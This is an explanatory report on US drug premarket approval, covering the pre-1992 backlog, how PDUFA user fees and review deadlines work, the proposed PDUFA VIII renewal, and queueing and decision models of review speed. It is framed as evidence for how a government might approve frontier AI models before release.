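# User fees, review deadlines and the speed of premarket approval, from drugs to frontier AI

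## Premarket approval and the drug backlog before 1992

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Since 1992, under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), companies have paid for much of that work, and in return the FDA has promised to decide on their applications by set dates. The act runs for five years at a time. By fiscal year 2025, user fees made up more than 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*.

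People have argued about user fees tied to review deadlines since before the arrangement existed. Most of the argument is about whether money and deadlines can make an approval agency fast without making it careless or beholden to the companies that pay. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. A government that wanted to approve AI models before release would need an agency able to keep up with developers who may release several models within weeks, and somebody would have to pay for it. Drug regulation offers more than thirty years of evidence on both speed and funding.

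### Checking before sale and acting after harm

Premarket approval forbids a company to sell a product until a public authority has examined the evidence and approved it. The alternative is to let companies sell first and step in after harm appears, with seizures, lawsuits or prosecutions. Premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the company and keeps the product off the market until the company meets it, whereas under the alternative the product can stay on sale until someone proves a case against it.

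The United States began with the second approach. A federal law of 1906 banned mislabelled and adulterated drugs, but companies did not have to submit anything before selling, and the government bore the burden of proof. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a diabetes medicine. Officials took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury found in his favor.

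The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they marketed it. Congress passed it only after a medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze killed 107 people. If the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the company could sell the drug, according to the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, so the system was still closer to notification than to approval. But officials could hold a drug back by asking for more data. In the early 1960s the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to clear thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, because the company's safety evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Europe, Canada and elsewhere the drug left thousands of children with shortened or missing limbs.

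The disaster led both houses of Congress to pass a much stronger law unanimously. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) required a company to offer "substantial evidence" that its drug worked, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The company also needed an FDA approval in effect before shipping the drug across state lines, so FDA inaction, which had previously let a drug onto the market, now kept it off.

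The 1962 law also gave the agency 180 days from filing to approve a drug or offer the applicant a hearing on whether it was approvable, unless the two sides agreed on more time. A company that insisted on the deadline could win only a hearing, so it had good reason to agree to wait. The FDA almost never met the deadline in the thirty years before companies began paying user fees.

### A drug's path, and two ways to get the decision wrong

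Most of a drug's development happens before the FDA's review begins. A company tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals. If the results look promising, it applies to test the drug in people, and trials may start after 30 days unless the FDA judges them unsafe. The trials run in three phases, each with more participants than the last, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The company then compiles its data in a new drug application. Reviewers check whether the drug is safe and effective for the proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the factory can make the drug to a consistent quality.

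*FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a study by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes a review team made up of a medical officer for the human trials, a pharmacologist for the animal tests and a chemist for the manufacturing, supported by statisticians and other specialists. At the end of the review, the FDA either approves the drug or tells the company what is wrong, and the company may fix the application and try again. Many applications are never approved. Of the 700 submitted from 1987 to 1992, the FDA had approved 56% by May 1995, according to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995). The path from first exploration to decision averaged more than a decade, so even a slow review was a modest part of it. But review was the part the FDA controlled, and it came when the company had already done its main trials and had a product to sell.

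An approver can make two kinds of error. It can approve a drug that turns out to be dangerous or useless, or it can refuse or delay a drug that works. The public sees the first far more easily, because victims like thalidomide's can be photographed, while a patient who dies for want of a drug still under review may never have heard of it. *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, the FDA's own account of how fees began, by Woodcock and Junod, describes how the agency learned from thalidomide that it would be praised only for caution and that it took a risk only when it approved a drug. FDA officials told GAO that congressional hearings in the late 1960s had also leaned toward not approving drugs, though they thought Congress leaned the other way in 1980.

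### Review times before fees

Speed has two measures that people often confuse. Review time is how long one application takes from submission to decision. Throughput is the number of reviews an agency completes in a given period. An agency can take two years on every application and still have high throughput if it has enough staff to review many at once. When applications arrive faster than the agency finishes them, a backlog forms and review times grow, even if no reviewer slows down.

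For a 1980 study, GAO tracked all 132 applications that companies had submitted in 1975. The FDA approved one within the legal limit of six months and a total of 69 by May 1979. Those approvals took an average of 20 months, 17 with the FDA and 3 with the companies. Drugs that the FDA classed as important took slightly longer (21 months) than the rest (19 months).

The FDA's own average from the same period was 34 months. GAO explained in June 1979 testimony that the agency had averaged over every application it approved in fiscal year 1978, including some that had been waiting for years. GAO had looked only at applications that arrived in 1975, and its average left out the 63 that the FDA had not approved when the count stopped. The FDA's method gives a high number when an agency is working through old cases, while GAO's gives a low one if slow cases are still pending.

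GAO also compared approval times for 14 important drugs across six countries:

| Country | Average approval time (months) |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 |
| Switzerland | 12 |
| Canada | 16 |
| Norway | 17 |
| United States | 23 |
| Sweden | 28 |

The US health department objected that the sample favored drugs that other countries had approved first, and that GAO had relied on interviews for its foreign information. The objection to the sample has some merit, since a drug approved only in the United States could not have been among the 14, but this bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 5 months and 23.

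Britain approved drugs faster partly because it left some of the checking until after approval. British officials told GAO that they could release a drug after less extensive trials because they trusted their system for catching side effects after sale. Britain collected about as many adverse reaction reports as the United States, which had six times as many doctors and dentists.

GAO blamed both the FDA and the drug companies for the slow American process. The FDA's guidelines were vague, and in 17 of 45 applications that GAO studied closely, the reviewer had changed partway through, which often meant starting over. Many reviewers didn't tell companies about deficiencies until every colleague had finished. Companies sent in incomplete applications and were slow to fix them, and the FDA asked for more data on 129 of the 132. According to Woodcock and Junod, companies in the 1980s would submit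 applications with blank pages for studies still under way, to start the review clock, and then add new uses for the drug during the review. Divisions set applications aside for unspecified periods while one group waited for another. In 1989 one office of 66 people had two computers. Reviewing a badly assembled application could take six or seven years.

Some improvement came without new money. GAO found in a follow-up report, *Results Encouraging but Progress Slow*, that important drugs submitted in 1979 and 1980 moved 36% faster than those from 1976 and 1977. This comparison may overstate the improvement, since the slowest of the later applications could still have been pending. Even so, applications submitted in 1987 still took an average of 33 months to win approval, by GAO's 1995 count. The median for that year was 29 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription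 Drug User Fee Act* (2008).

Approval times began to fall again before the FDA collected any fees. GAO found that applications submitted in 1990 took an average of 25 months to be approved, eight months less than those submitted in 1987, and most of that reviewing was over by the time the fee law passed. The average for 1992 submissions was 19 months. Averages for later years are biased downward because slow applications had less time to be approved. A more reliable measure, the share of all applications approved within two years, also improved, from 23% for 1987 submissions to 39% for 1992 submissions. Fees may have sped up the last of these reviews, which continued after the law took effect, but they cannot explain the earlier part of the decline. Any estimate of the effect of fees therefore has to account for the existing trend.

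### The drug lag and the AIDS protests

Critics used the term "drug lag" for the interval between a medicine's arrival in other countries and its arrival in the United States. The best known of them, the pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna, set out the case in *Regulation and Drug Development* in 1975. Time's *The Drug Lag* reported their comparison of the United States with Britain, which found that of 180 new drugs introduced in the two countries in the decade from 1962, only 21 had first become available in the United States alone. GAO's examples included propranolol, an important advance against high blood pressure, which reached British patients more than seven years before American ones.

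One much-repeated estimate of deaths caused by the lag concerns nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill that the United States cleared five years after Britain. Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from more dangerous sedatives in the meantime, a figure that Econlib cites from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1974 study. The estimate depends on how many users of the older pills would have switched, which nobody could observe. The argument also suited drugmakers, and the industry used the lag throughout the 1970s to attack strict regulation, according to the history *Orphans in the Market*. Woodcock and Junod respond on the agency's behalf that talk of its indifference to new treatments was always an exaggeration, and that the more rigorous science required after 1962 made some delay inevitable. The two sides largely agreed on when drugs reached patients, but disagreed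 about how much of the delay did any good.

During the AIDS epidemic, dying patients took up the case against delay, which through the 1980s had come mostly from companies and free-market scholars. The FDA's culture centered on avoiding the approval of harmful drugs, but these patients were more concerned about delays to useful ones. Protesters carried tombstones and lay down as if dead outside the agency's headquarters. Members of the activist groups ACT UP and Project Inform also learned the science well enough to argue with the agency's experts and propose changes of their own, according to *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy*. They won wider access to experimental treatments and faster approval. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* estimates that they sped up approval by two years or more.

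### How fees became acceptable

A user fee is a payment that a regulated company owes the agency reviewing it, whatever the agency decides. White House budget officials had wanted the FDA to charge user fees since the 1950s, but the agency and its parent department refused for three decades. They argued mainly that drug review protected the public, so the public should pay for it through taxes. They also argued that companies would pass any fee on in higher prices, which would hurt the poor and the elderly most.

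In its last and most detailed refusal, in 1983, the FDA raised many of the objections critics would later make. Officials worried that the public would suspect a conflict of interest behind any controversial decision. They wrote that a fund built on fees would make the agency "very dependent" on collecting them, and that companies would seek more influence over reviews once they were paying substantial fees. Such influence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense.

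The Congressional Research Service says the FDA asked for fees for decades while the industry resisted. That is hard to accept for the years before 1985, because Woodcock and Junod document the agency's refusals from 1958 through 1983. In 1985 the federal deficit led the agency to reverse itself and propose fees, which Frank Young, then commissioner, later called "a moment of desperation." Each year the administration wrote fees into the FDA's budget in place of tax money, and Congress rejected the fees and restored the money, sometimes so late that staff received letters warning of layoffs. By the 1993 budget, the proposed fees had reached $200 million out of $971 million.

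Drug companies called the 1985 proposal a tax on innovation. More specifically, they objected that the money would go to the Treasury to reduce the deficit and never reach the reviewers. Gerald Mossinghoff, who became president of the industry's trade association after running the Patent Office, saw a way around this because applicants' fees funded that entire office. The association named four conditions for its support: fees had to add to the FDA's regular appropriation, go only to drug and biologics review, be reasonable in size, and come with a long-term commitment to reform the review process. BIO (2026), the biotechnology companies' trade body, lists nearly the same terms and adds that the FDA had to meet specific review targets.

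Paying fees for faster reviews was a good bargain for companies. The FDA estimated at the time that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million, while the standard application fee for 1993, one of three kinds of fee, was about $100,000. A review that ended one day sooner therefore paid for the application fee three times over. The FDA had an interest in a high estimate by then, but even at a tenth of that figure, finishing about three days sooner would have covered the fee. The industry's total fees were due to reach $84 million in 1997 (Henkel, 1995, *User Fees to Fund Faster Reviews*), about the cost of eight or nine months of delay for one drug on the FDA's estimate.

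Congress was the last to accept user fees. Senator Edward Kennedy had fiercely opposed them, fearing that they would make the FDA beholden to the industry. By 1992 he and Representative Henry Waxman had come to believe that delays harmed patients and that thin budgets were contributing to a poor mindset among reviewers. FDA Commissioner David Kessler told Congress that fees were critical to the agency's future. The FDA and the industry reached agreement by August 10, and the House and Senate passed the bill in the first week of October. President George H. W. Bush, who had campaigned on a promise of no new taxes, signed it on October 29, days before the election.

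According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error*, critics immediately charged that the law created a dangerous conflict of interest. The officials who had sought the fees did not think them ideal either. In 2007 Young asked a panel of former commissioners whether they would rather have had PDUFA or the same sum from Congress. All of them chose the money from Congress, including Kessler, who answered, "Appropriations, no question."

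## How the fee-for-deadline agreement works

The agreement consists of a statute and a commitment letter. The statute lets the FDA collect fees, sets the formula for the amounts and limits what the agency may spend them on. The deadlines are in the commitment letter, which the FDA negotiates with industry for each five-year cycle and which is not law. A company therefore has a legal duty to pay but no legal right to an answer by the promised date. In 2022, Congress received the draft statute and the list of goals for the current cycle (PDUFA VII) as separate enclosures to a single cover letter, which the Congressional Record (2022) reprints. Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024).

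### Who pays, and how much

Companies pay an application fee and an annual program fee. The application fee is due the day a company submits a new drug application. For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, it is $4,600,753 if approval depends on clinical trial data and half that if it does not, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The program fee is $416,857 for each approved prescription product a company sells. Each strength of a drug counts as a product, but the FDA charges no more than five program fees for the products in one approved application. A company selling a drug in seven strengths would pay five fees, or about $2.1 million a year.

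By the FDA's original estimate of what delay costs a manufacturer, the first application fees equaled the cost of a few hours of delay, and today's fee equals the cost of about two weeks. Adjusting the estimate for inflation would reduce that to less than a week, so a faster review is still a bargain for a company with a drug that will sell.

Some applicants pay less or nothing. A small business can get a waiver for its first application, and drugs for rare diseases are exempt unless the application also covers a more common condition. The FDA can also waive a fee to protect public health, or when the fee would seriously hinder innovation. It returns 75% of the fee when it refuses to accept an application for review. A company does not pay again when it resubmits an application that the FDA turned down.

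The FDA sets these rates to meet an annual revenue target. The statute fixes a base amount and adjusts it each year for inflation, workload and a few other costs. The FDA aims to raise 80% of the target from program fees and 20% from application fees, and sets each rate based on how many payers it expects. For fiscal year 2025, the target was $1.479 billion and the agency collected $1.458 billion, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. For 2027, the base amount is $1.515 billion before adjustments, nearly 6% more than the year before, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. Raising that amount would take roughly 66 full application fees and 2,900 program fees. Both rates fell, by 1.7% for applications and 5.7% for programs, which can happen when the FDA expects more companies to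 pay.

Until 2017, application fees, yearly fees on factories and yearly fees on products each supplied a third of the revenue. The shift toward yearly program fees made the agency's income steadier, because the number of paying applications swings from year to year (application fees fell short of their target in 2024 and recovered in 2025). Approving a drug adds little to the FDA's income, despite the charge that the agency earns money this way. The new drug starts to owe program fees, but the formula sets the total for the year, so one more payer mostly lowers the rate for everyone else. The agency's funding depends much more on the industry as a whole, and on the next renewal of the law, than on any one decision.

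The FDA pools the fees and spends them on whatever the statute allows, so a company's fee does not pay specifically for the review of its own drug. In 2025 the agency spent $1.360 billion of fee money, including $972 million on payroll, and fees and tax money together supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. The workload adjustment is meant to increase the money when applications increase, but hiring takes longer. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the FDA's drug center had filled one of the four reviewer positions it had created with that adjustment.

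### What Congress still has to pay

To make sure that fees add to the FDA's tax funding, as industry had insisted, the statute sets conditions, known as triggers, that must hold every year before the FDA can collect or spend any fees:

- Congress must appropriate at least as much for the whole agency's salaries and expenses as it did in fiscal year 1997, after inflation.
- The FDA must spend at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, again after inflation.
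- Congress must name the amount of fees in that year's appropriation act.

The FDA easily meets both spending floors. In 2025 the agency-wide floor was $1.594 billion, and Congress appropriated $3.522 billion. The floor for drug review was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. Congress could have cut the tax money for drug review by more than a quarter without stopping the fees.

The floors keep Congress from withdrawing the funding it already provided in 1997, but they do not make it share the cost of growth, most of which companies have covered. Fees paid for 7% of the drug review program in fiscal year 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2025 the share was about 77%, with $1.360 billion from fees and $399 million from taxes.

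### The clocks

The current commitment letter is FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. In it the agency promises to decide on 90% of each kind of submission within a set time:

| Submission | Standard review | Priority review | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel drug or new biological product | 10 months | 6 months | After a 60-day filing period |
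| Other new drug application | 10 months | 6 months | On receipt |
| New use for an approved drug | 10 months | 6 months | On receipt |
| Resubmission with minor changes | 2 months | 2 months | On receipt |
| Resubmission with substantial new material | 6 months | 6 months | On receipt |

A novel drug is one whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments. The letter also has goals for changes in how companies manufacture approved drugs. Of the 3,691 fiscal year 2024 submissions that had reached a decision or a deadline by September 2025, 3,207 were for these manufacturing changes and 69 were for novel drugs and new biological products.

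The first agreement set a deadline of 12 months for standard reviews and six months for priority reviews. The second, in 1997, cut the standard deadline to 10 months and left the priority deadline unchanged.

During the filing period, the FDA has 60 days from receipt to check whether an application is complete enough to review, and either accept it, which the agency calls filing, or refuse it. A company can no longer start the clock by submitting blank pages for unfinished studies, as some did in the 1980s. Since PDUFA V began in fiscal year 2013, the clock for novel drugs has started only after the 60 days, though reviewers begin work when the application arrives.

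For a novel drug, a 10-month standard review therefore means about 12 months from submission, the same as the first agreement allowed, and a six-month priority review means about eight. Any comparison of novel drug reviews before and after 2012 has to allow for the extra two months, because the official goals stayed at 10 and six months while companies could expect to wait longer.

### From submission to goal date

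Suppose a company submits a novel drug on January 15, 2027. The goal date, by which the FDA has promised to act, follows from the letter's rules, and so do several earlier dates:

| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| Company submits and owes the fee | January 15, 2027 | January 15, 2027 |
| Last day for minor items that the FDA agreed to accept late | February 14, 2027 | February 14, 2027 |
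| FDA files the application and the clock starts | March 16, 2027 | March 16, 2027 |
| FDA sends the company its timeline and any early concerns | March 30, 2027 | March 30, 2027 |
| Usual latest date for a late-cycle meeting | October 16, 2027 | July 16, 2027 |
| Goal date | January 16, 2028 | September 16, 2027 |
| Goal date after one extension | April 16, 2028 | December 16, 2027 |

The meetings matter as much as the final date. The company would normally have met the FDA by mid-November 2026, before submitting, to agree on what a complete application should contain. Around the middle of the review, FDA staff call the company to report significant problems and request any further information they need. The late-cycle meeting covers any remaining problems. The FDA intends to finish its main scientific reviews before that meeting, so in practice the reviewers' own deadline for a standard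 review is about three months before the goal date. The meeting's timing is slightly different if a committee of outside experts will discuss the drug.

The FDA can extend the goal date by three months if the company submits a major amendment, such as the report of a new trial, or if reviewers discover a factory the company failed to list. It can grant only one extension per round of review. Except in rare cases, the agency is supposed to extend only when the new material could fix a deficiency and lead to approval without another round.

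### A date to decide, not to approve

A goal date obliges the FDA to decide on an application, but not to approve it. The commitment letter defines "review and act on" as completing the review and issuing an action letter. If the FDA does not approve the drug in its present form, it can still meet the goal by sending a complete response by that date. This letter lists the deficiencies in detail and, where appropriate, what the company would have to do about them.

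The FDA can meet nearly all its deadlines even when roughly a quarter to a third of applications fail at the first attempt. Among applications filed in fiscal year 2024, it had approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first round, according to preliminary figures in FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. For novel drugs and new biological products submitted that year, it acted on time on 38 of 40 priority applications and on 27 of the 29 standard applications that had come due.

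Suppose the FDA sent a complete response for the drug in the example on January 16, 2028, and the company resubmitted on June 1 with a new trial. The next goal date would be December 1, 2028, if the next agreement keeps the current review goals. If the FDA gave its final answer that day, it would have met both goals, but more than 22 months would have passed since the first submission. Goal dates limit how long the FDA takes in each round, but the total also depends on how many rounds a drug needs and how long the company takes between them.

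Missing a goal date has few direct consequences. The drug does not go on sale by default, as it could under the 1938 law, and the company gets no refund. The FDA counts the application as overdue, reports its totals to Congress every year and explains any missed goals in a corrective action report. A decision a week late counts the same as one a year late, so once the date has passed, the goal itself gives the agency no further reason to hurry.

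The 90% threshold leaves some room for hard cases, but much less when there are few applications. The FDA met all 10 of its review goals for 2024. By September 30, 2025, it was behind on two of the 10 for that year's submissions, although all 22 of its decisions on novel drugs and new biological products were on time. One of those two goals covered priority applications for drugs that were not novel. There were only eight of these, so after one late decision the FDA could reach at most 88%.

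The agency faces no legal penalty for missing the goals, but it has strong reasons to meet them. Fees supply three-quarters of its review money. The companies that pay them negotiate the next agreement, and Congress sees the on-time percentages when it decides whether to renew the fees.

### What the fees may pay for

At first the FDA could spend fees only on work between a company's submission and the agency's decision, such as reading applications, writing to companies about deficiencies and inspecting factories. The renewals of 1997, 2002 and 2007 expanded the permitted uses, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA may now also spend fees on its work with companies that are still testing a drug in the laboratory or in patients, and on safety work after approval, including systems that collect reports of side effects, follow-up studies, label changes and programs to manage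 the risks of particular drugs.

This restriction matters more as the fee share rises. If companies pay for three-quarters of a program but their money can go only to premarket review, all other work has to be funded from the remaining quarter. A safety office could fall behind while premarket review offices hire more staff.

But most of the new deadlines concern the FDA's dealings with companies. The agreement now has 32 procedural goals in addition to the review goals. Many commit the FDA to answering companies' meeting requests, holding the meetings and sending out minutes, all within a set number of days. For 2024 these goals covered 12,770 actions, more than three times the number of review decisions, and the FDA met 25 of the 32.

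Ongoing safety monitoring of drugs on the market has no such goals, and neither does the review of requests to begin human trials, as the FDA acknowledges. A few narrower safety tasks do have them. Since fiscal year 2024, for example, the FDA has aimed to review within 90 days the methods companies propose for checking whether a drug's risk program works. It committed to meeting that goal 50% of the time at first and 90% from 2026. When the same staff do both kinds of work, they are likely to finish the tasks with deadlines first.

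### The renewal due in 2027

The current fee law expires on September 30, 2027. If Congress has not renewed it by then, the FDA loses the power to collect the fees, as BIO notes. The five-year limit also means that the deadlines must be reconsidered regularly. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry negotiate a new letter, and the agency consults patient and consumer groups separately.

The reauthorization process for the next cycle, PDUFA VIII, began with a public meeting in July 2025. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said there that he would like to see lower fees, but only after making sure the program worked well (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). Negotiations with industry started in November 2025, and on May 20, 2026, the FDA told patient and consumer groups that the negotiations had ended (FDA, 2026). In August 2026, the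 agency published its proposed commitment letter for fiscal years 2028 to 2032.

The proposal keeps the existing review goals for new drugs and for manufacturing changes (Eglovitch, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). The FDA would still aim to act on 90% of standard applications in 10 months and 90% of priority applications in six. Most of the changes affect how the agency and companies communicate during development and review. The FDA would also hire an outside assessor to study why first rounds of review end in complete responses, missed dates or extensions, with a final report due by March 31, 2032.

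FDA inspectors sometimes find problems at a drug's factory late in a review, and the agency may then have to send a complete response even if it is satisfied with the drug. Under the PDUFA VIII proposal, the FDA would warn the company that the inspection findings might block approval, and the company could ask for a meeting about its repairs. The agency could then extend the goal date once, by three months, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

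This could help both sides. A company that gets a complete response has to fix the problem, resubmit and often wait up to six months for a new decision, so a three-month extension would usually be quicker. The FDA could finish the case in one round and still count it as on time. But the on-time percentage would be slightly easier to achieve than before, so a reader comparing the two cycles would need to know how often the agency used the extension.

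The proposal would cut base revenue by a net $48.3 million, or about 3% of the 2027 base, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). It would remove about $56.0 million for administrative savings and add about $7.8 million for new positions, with the difference due to rounding. It would also end two yearly additions to the fee total that pay for recruiting, limit the workload adjustment and reduce the maximum reserve the FDA may hold. From fiscal year 2030, the agency could adjust revenue again if an outside contractor finds that the FDA has become more efficient.

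These cuts would follow what the FDA calls "high attrition" during the current cycle, according to Brossi, Werner and Klock (2026), in *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters*. In response, the proposal sets aside money that the FDA could use only to hire and retain people for drug review, with the aim of bringing staffing back to its 2025 level. The FDA would thus be promising the same speed on slightly less money while rebuilding its workforce. Administrative savings could cover a 3% cut. The limit on the workload adjustment could matter more if applications increased sharply, because that adjustment keeps total fees in line with demand.

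Some changes to the fees would need new legislation. A company whose drug entered the market under the rare-disease exemption would pay half an application fee when it first sought approval for a more common condition. Only US companies would qualify for the small-business waiver, and applications with early trial data from the United States would get a discount.

The public had until October 16, 2026 to comment on the proposal. The FDA can revise it but must send it to Congress by January 15, 2027. Congress then has until September 30 to pass a new law. Last time, the president signed the renewal on the final day. The FDA had to plead with companies to pay their program fees promptly and still drew on its reserves, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects 'Majority' Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*.

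If Congress renewed the law late, many applications would still be under review when it expired. The novel drug submitted on January 15, 2027 would have a standard goal date three and a half months after the present law expires. The company would have paid its fee long before, but the last part of the review would rely on money that Congress had not yet authorized the FDA to collect. The agency carried $414 million of fees forward at the end of fiscal year 2025. If the FDA could use all of that money and spent it at that year's rate, it would last about 16 weeks, just long enough to reach the goal date.

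## What theory predicts about capacity, deadlines and industry money

PDUFA changed three things at once. The FDA hired more reviewers, promised to decide by set dates, and began to rely on money from the companies whose drugs it reviews. A government could copy any one of these without the others, for example by paying for reviewers out of taxes or by imposing deadlines without providing money. Their effects are hard to separate in the record. Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, thought it nearly impossible to assess the deadlines directly, because the FDA's staff nearly doubled between 1988 and 2002. Theory predicts a different pattern for each change, which helps to tell their effects apart.

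### More reviewers

In the simplest model of a queue, a single server handles one case at a time. Cases arrive at random moments, and the time each one takes varies at random around an average. If the server can finish more cases a year than arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are yearly numbers and the answer is in years. For an agency, this gives:

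| Reviews the agency can do in a year | Applications arriving in a year | Average time in system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 18 days |
| 100 | 95 | 73 days |
| 100 | 99 | 1 year |
| 110 | 99 | 33 days |

An agency that can do 100 reviews a year spends less than four days on each, so almost all of the one-year total in the third row is waiting. A queue forms even though the agency can keep up on average, because applications come in clusters and the agency cannot recover the hours it lost in quiet spells. The total time depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. Going from 100 reviews to 110 widens that gap from 1 to 11 and cuts the time by more than 90%. Another 10% increase in capacity would save only about 17 more days. If 105 applications arrived each year at an agency that could do 100, the formula would no longer apply, and the backlog would grow by five a year without limit.

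If the FDA was close to full capacity in the 1980s, a modest number of extra reviewers should have cut review times sharply, and later hiring should have reduced them less. An agency that falls slightly short of the staff it needs can also slow down quickly.

The model is unrealistic partly because FDA teams review many drugs in parallel and each review takes months. Suppose an agency has 50 teams that take an average of six months per application, so that it can again finish 100 a year. If 99 applications arrive in a year, the standard queueing formula for multiple servers gives an average wait of about 11 months for a free team. Five more teams would cut the wait to about 11 days, but the review would still take six months. To shorten the review, the agency would need more people on each application, better-prepared applications or less checking.

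The formula also gives a long-run average, which a queue this close to capacity would take a very long time to reach. In the one-server model with 100 reviews and 99 arrivals a year, it would take centuries, so no real agency would show an average of exactly one year. Arrivals also change with review speed. In *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues looked at drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that companies were less likely to develop drugs in disease categories where the FDA took longer. A faster agency should attract more applications, which would use up some of the added capacity.

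A second formula, Little's law, needs far fewer assumptions:

number under review = arrival rate × review time

If companies submit 50 novel drugs a year and each review takes 10 months, about 42 are under review at any moment. The 50 reviews take 500 months in total, and 500 spread over the 12 months of the year is about 42. The same calculation works for each class of application separately. If half of the 50 were priority drugs taking eight months and half were standard drugs taking 12, the agency would have about 17 priority and 25 standard applications under review, for the same total of 42.

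*A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (Little, 1961) proved Little's law for queues in a long-run steady state. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gave a simpler proof that the law holds exactly over any finite period, provided that cases already in the queue at the start count as arrivals. It holds whether cases arrive evenly or in bursts, and in whatever order the agency takes them, because each customer counted in line is also accumulating waiting time.

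Little's law describes what has happened and cannot forecast, but it can be used to calculate how much extra work it takes to clear a backlog. If reviews took 20 months and the same 50 drugs arrived each year, about 83 would be under review at any time. To cut review time to 10 months, the agency would have to finish about 42 extra applications once, and could then go back to finishing 50 a year. A temporary increase in staff can therefore shorten reviews permanently, as long as capacity afterwards stays comfortably above arrivals.

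### Why an agency waits

Reviewers partly decide how much work to do on a review, whereas queue formulas treat that amount as fixed. A reviewer can approve on the existing evidence or ask for more analysis. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, built the best-known theory of that choice. His *Protection without Capture* (2004) treats approval as an optimal stopping problem, a decision about when to stop gathering information and act.

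In this model the agency watches evidence of harm build up over time. The harm it has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger (the rate at which it harms people), z(t) is random noise and σ is the amount of noise. The agency does not know μ. It starts from its experience of drugs in general, whose danger has mean m and variance s, and combines that with the data:

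estimated danger = (m/s + X/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

At first the estimate stays close to m, the typical drug. As t grows, the data count for more and the agency's uncertainty shrinks.

Approving the drug brings the agency a payoff, A, which is larger when more patients need the drug and press for it. Approval also costs the agency reputation in proportion to the drug's danger. Carpenter assumes that the agency cannot undo this cost, since withdrawing a harmful drug shows everyone that approving it was a mistake. If the agency knew the true danger, it would approve whenever μ was below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. Because it is uncertain, it applies a stricter rule:

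approve when estimated danger ≤ δA − value of waiting

Waiting is valuable because more evidence might change the decision. Suppose a drug is 80% likely to be safe, and that approving a safe drug is worth 10 to the agency while approving a dangerous one is worth −30. Approving today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so a simple cost-benefit test favors approval. But if two more months of analysis would show whether the drug is safe, the agency could approve it only if it was, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Even if the delay reduces that by 1, waiting is worth 7, so a sensible agency would wait.

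The theory predicts that very quick approvals will be rare, because uncertainty is greatest at the start. It also predicts faster approval for drugs that many organized patients demand, as happened after the AIDS protests. Some drugs would never win approval, even if the agency never formally rejected anything, because their estimated danger would never fall far enough.

### What a deadline does to the decision

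Suppose that today is the goal date for the same drug, and that meeting it is worth 6 to the agency. Approving today is then worth 2 + 6 = 8, while waiting is still worth 7. So the agency approves a drug with a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, although the evidence has not improved. If the date passed without a decision, approving would no longer earn the extra 6, and the agency would again prefer to wait.

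Carpenter and Grimmer add such a bonus to a fuller version of the stopping model, in which evidence of a drug's quality arrives gradually and adverse events arrive as sudden setbacks. The bonus lowers the standard of evidence before the deadline, and the standard jumps back up after it. The agency then approves nothing for a short time, because a drug that fell just short of the lower standard needs time to reach the higher one. Approvals therefore form two clusters, one before the deadline and one some time after it.

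The paper describes a single downward shift in the agency's standard for approval that lasts until the deadline, which alone would speed up approvals throughout the review. But an agency that earns the same bonus on any day up to the goal date has little reason to decide early and forgo further evidence. Its standard should stay high for most of the review and drop as the date approaches, which would concentrate decisions in the final weeks.

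The extra drugs approved just before a deadline should be the marginal ones. A drug with strong evidence would meet the higher standard anyway, so only drugs that fall between the two standards are approved because of the deadline. The model therefore predicts more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline than among drugs approved at other times, though most of the drugs approved just before a deadline could still be sound.

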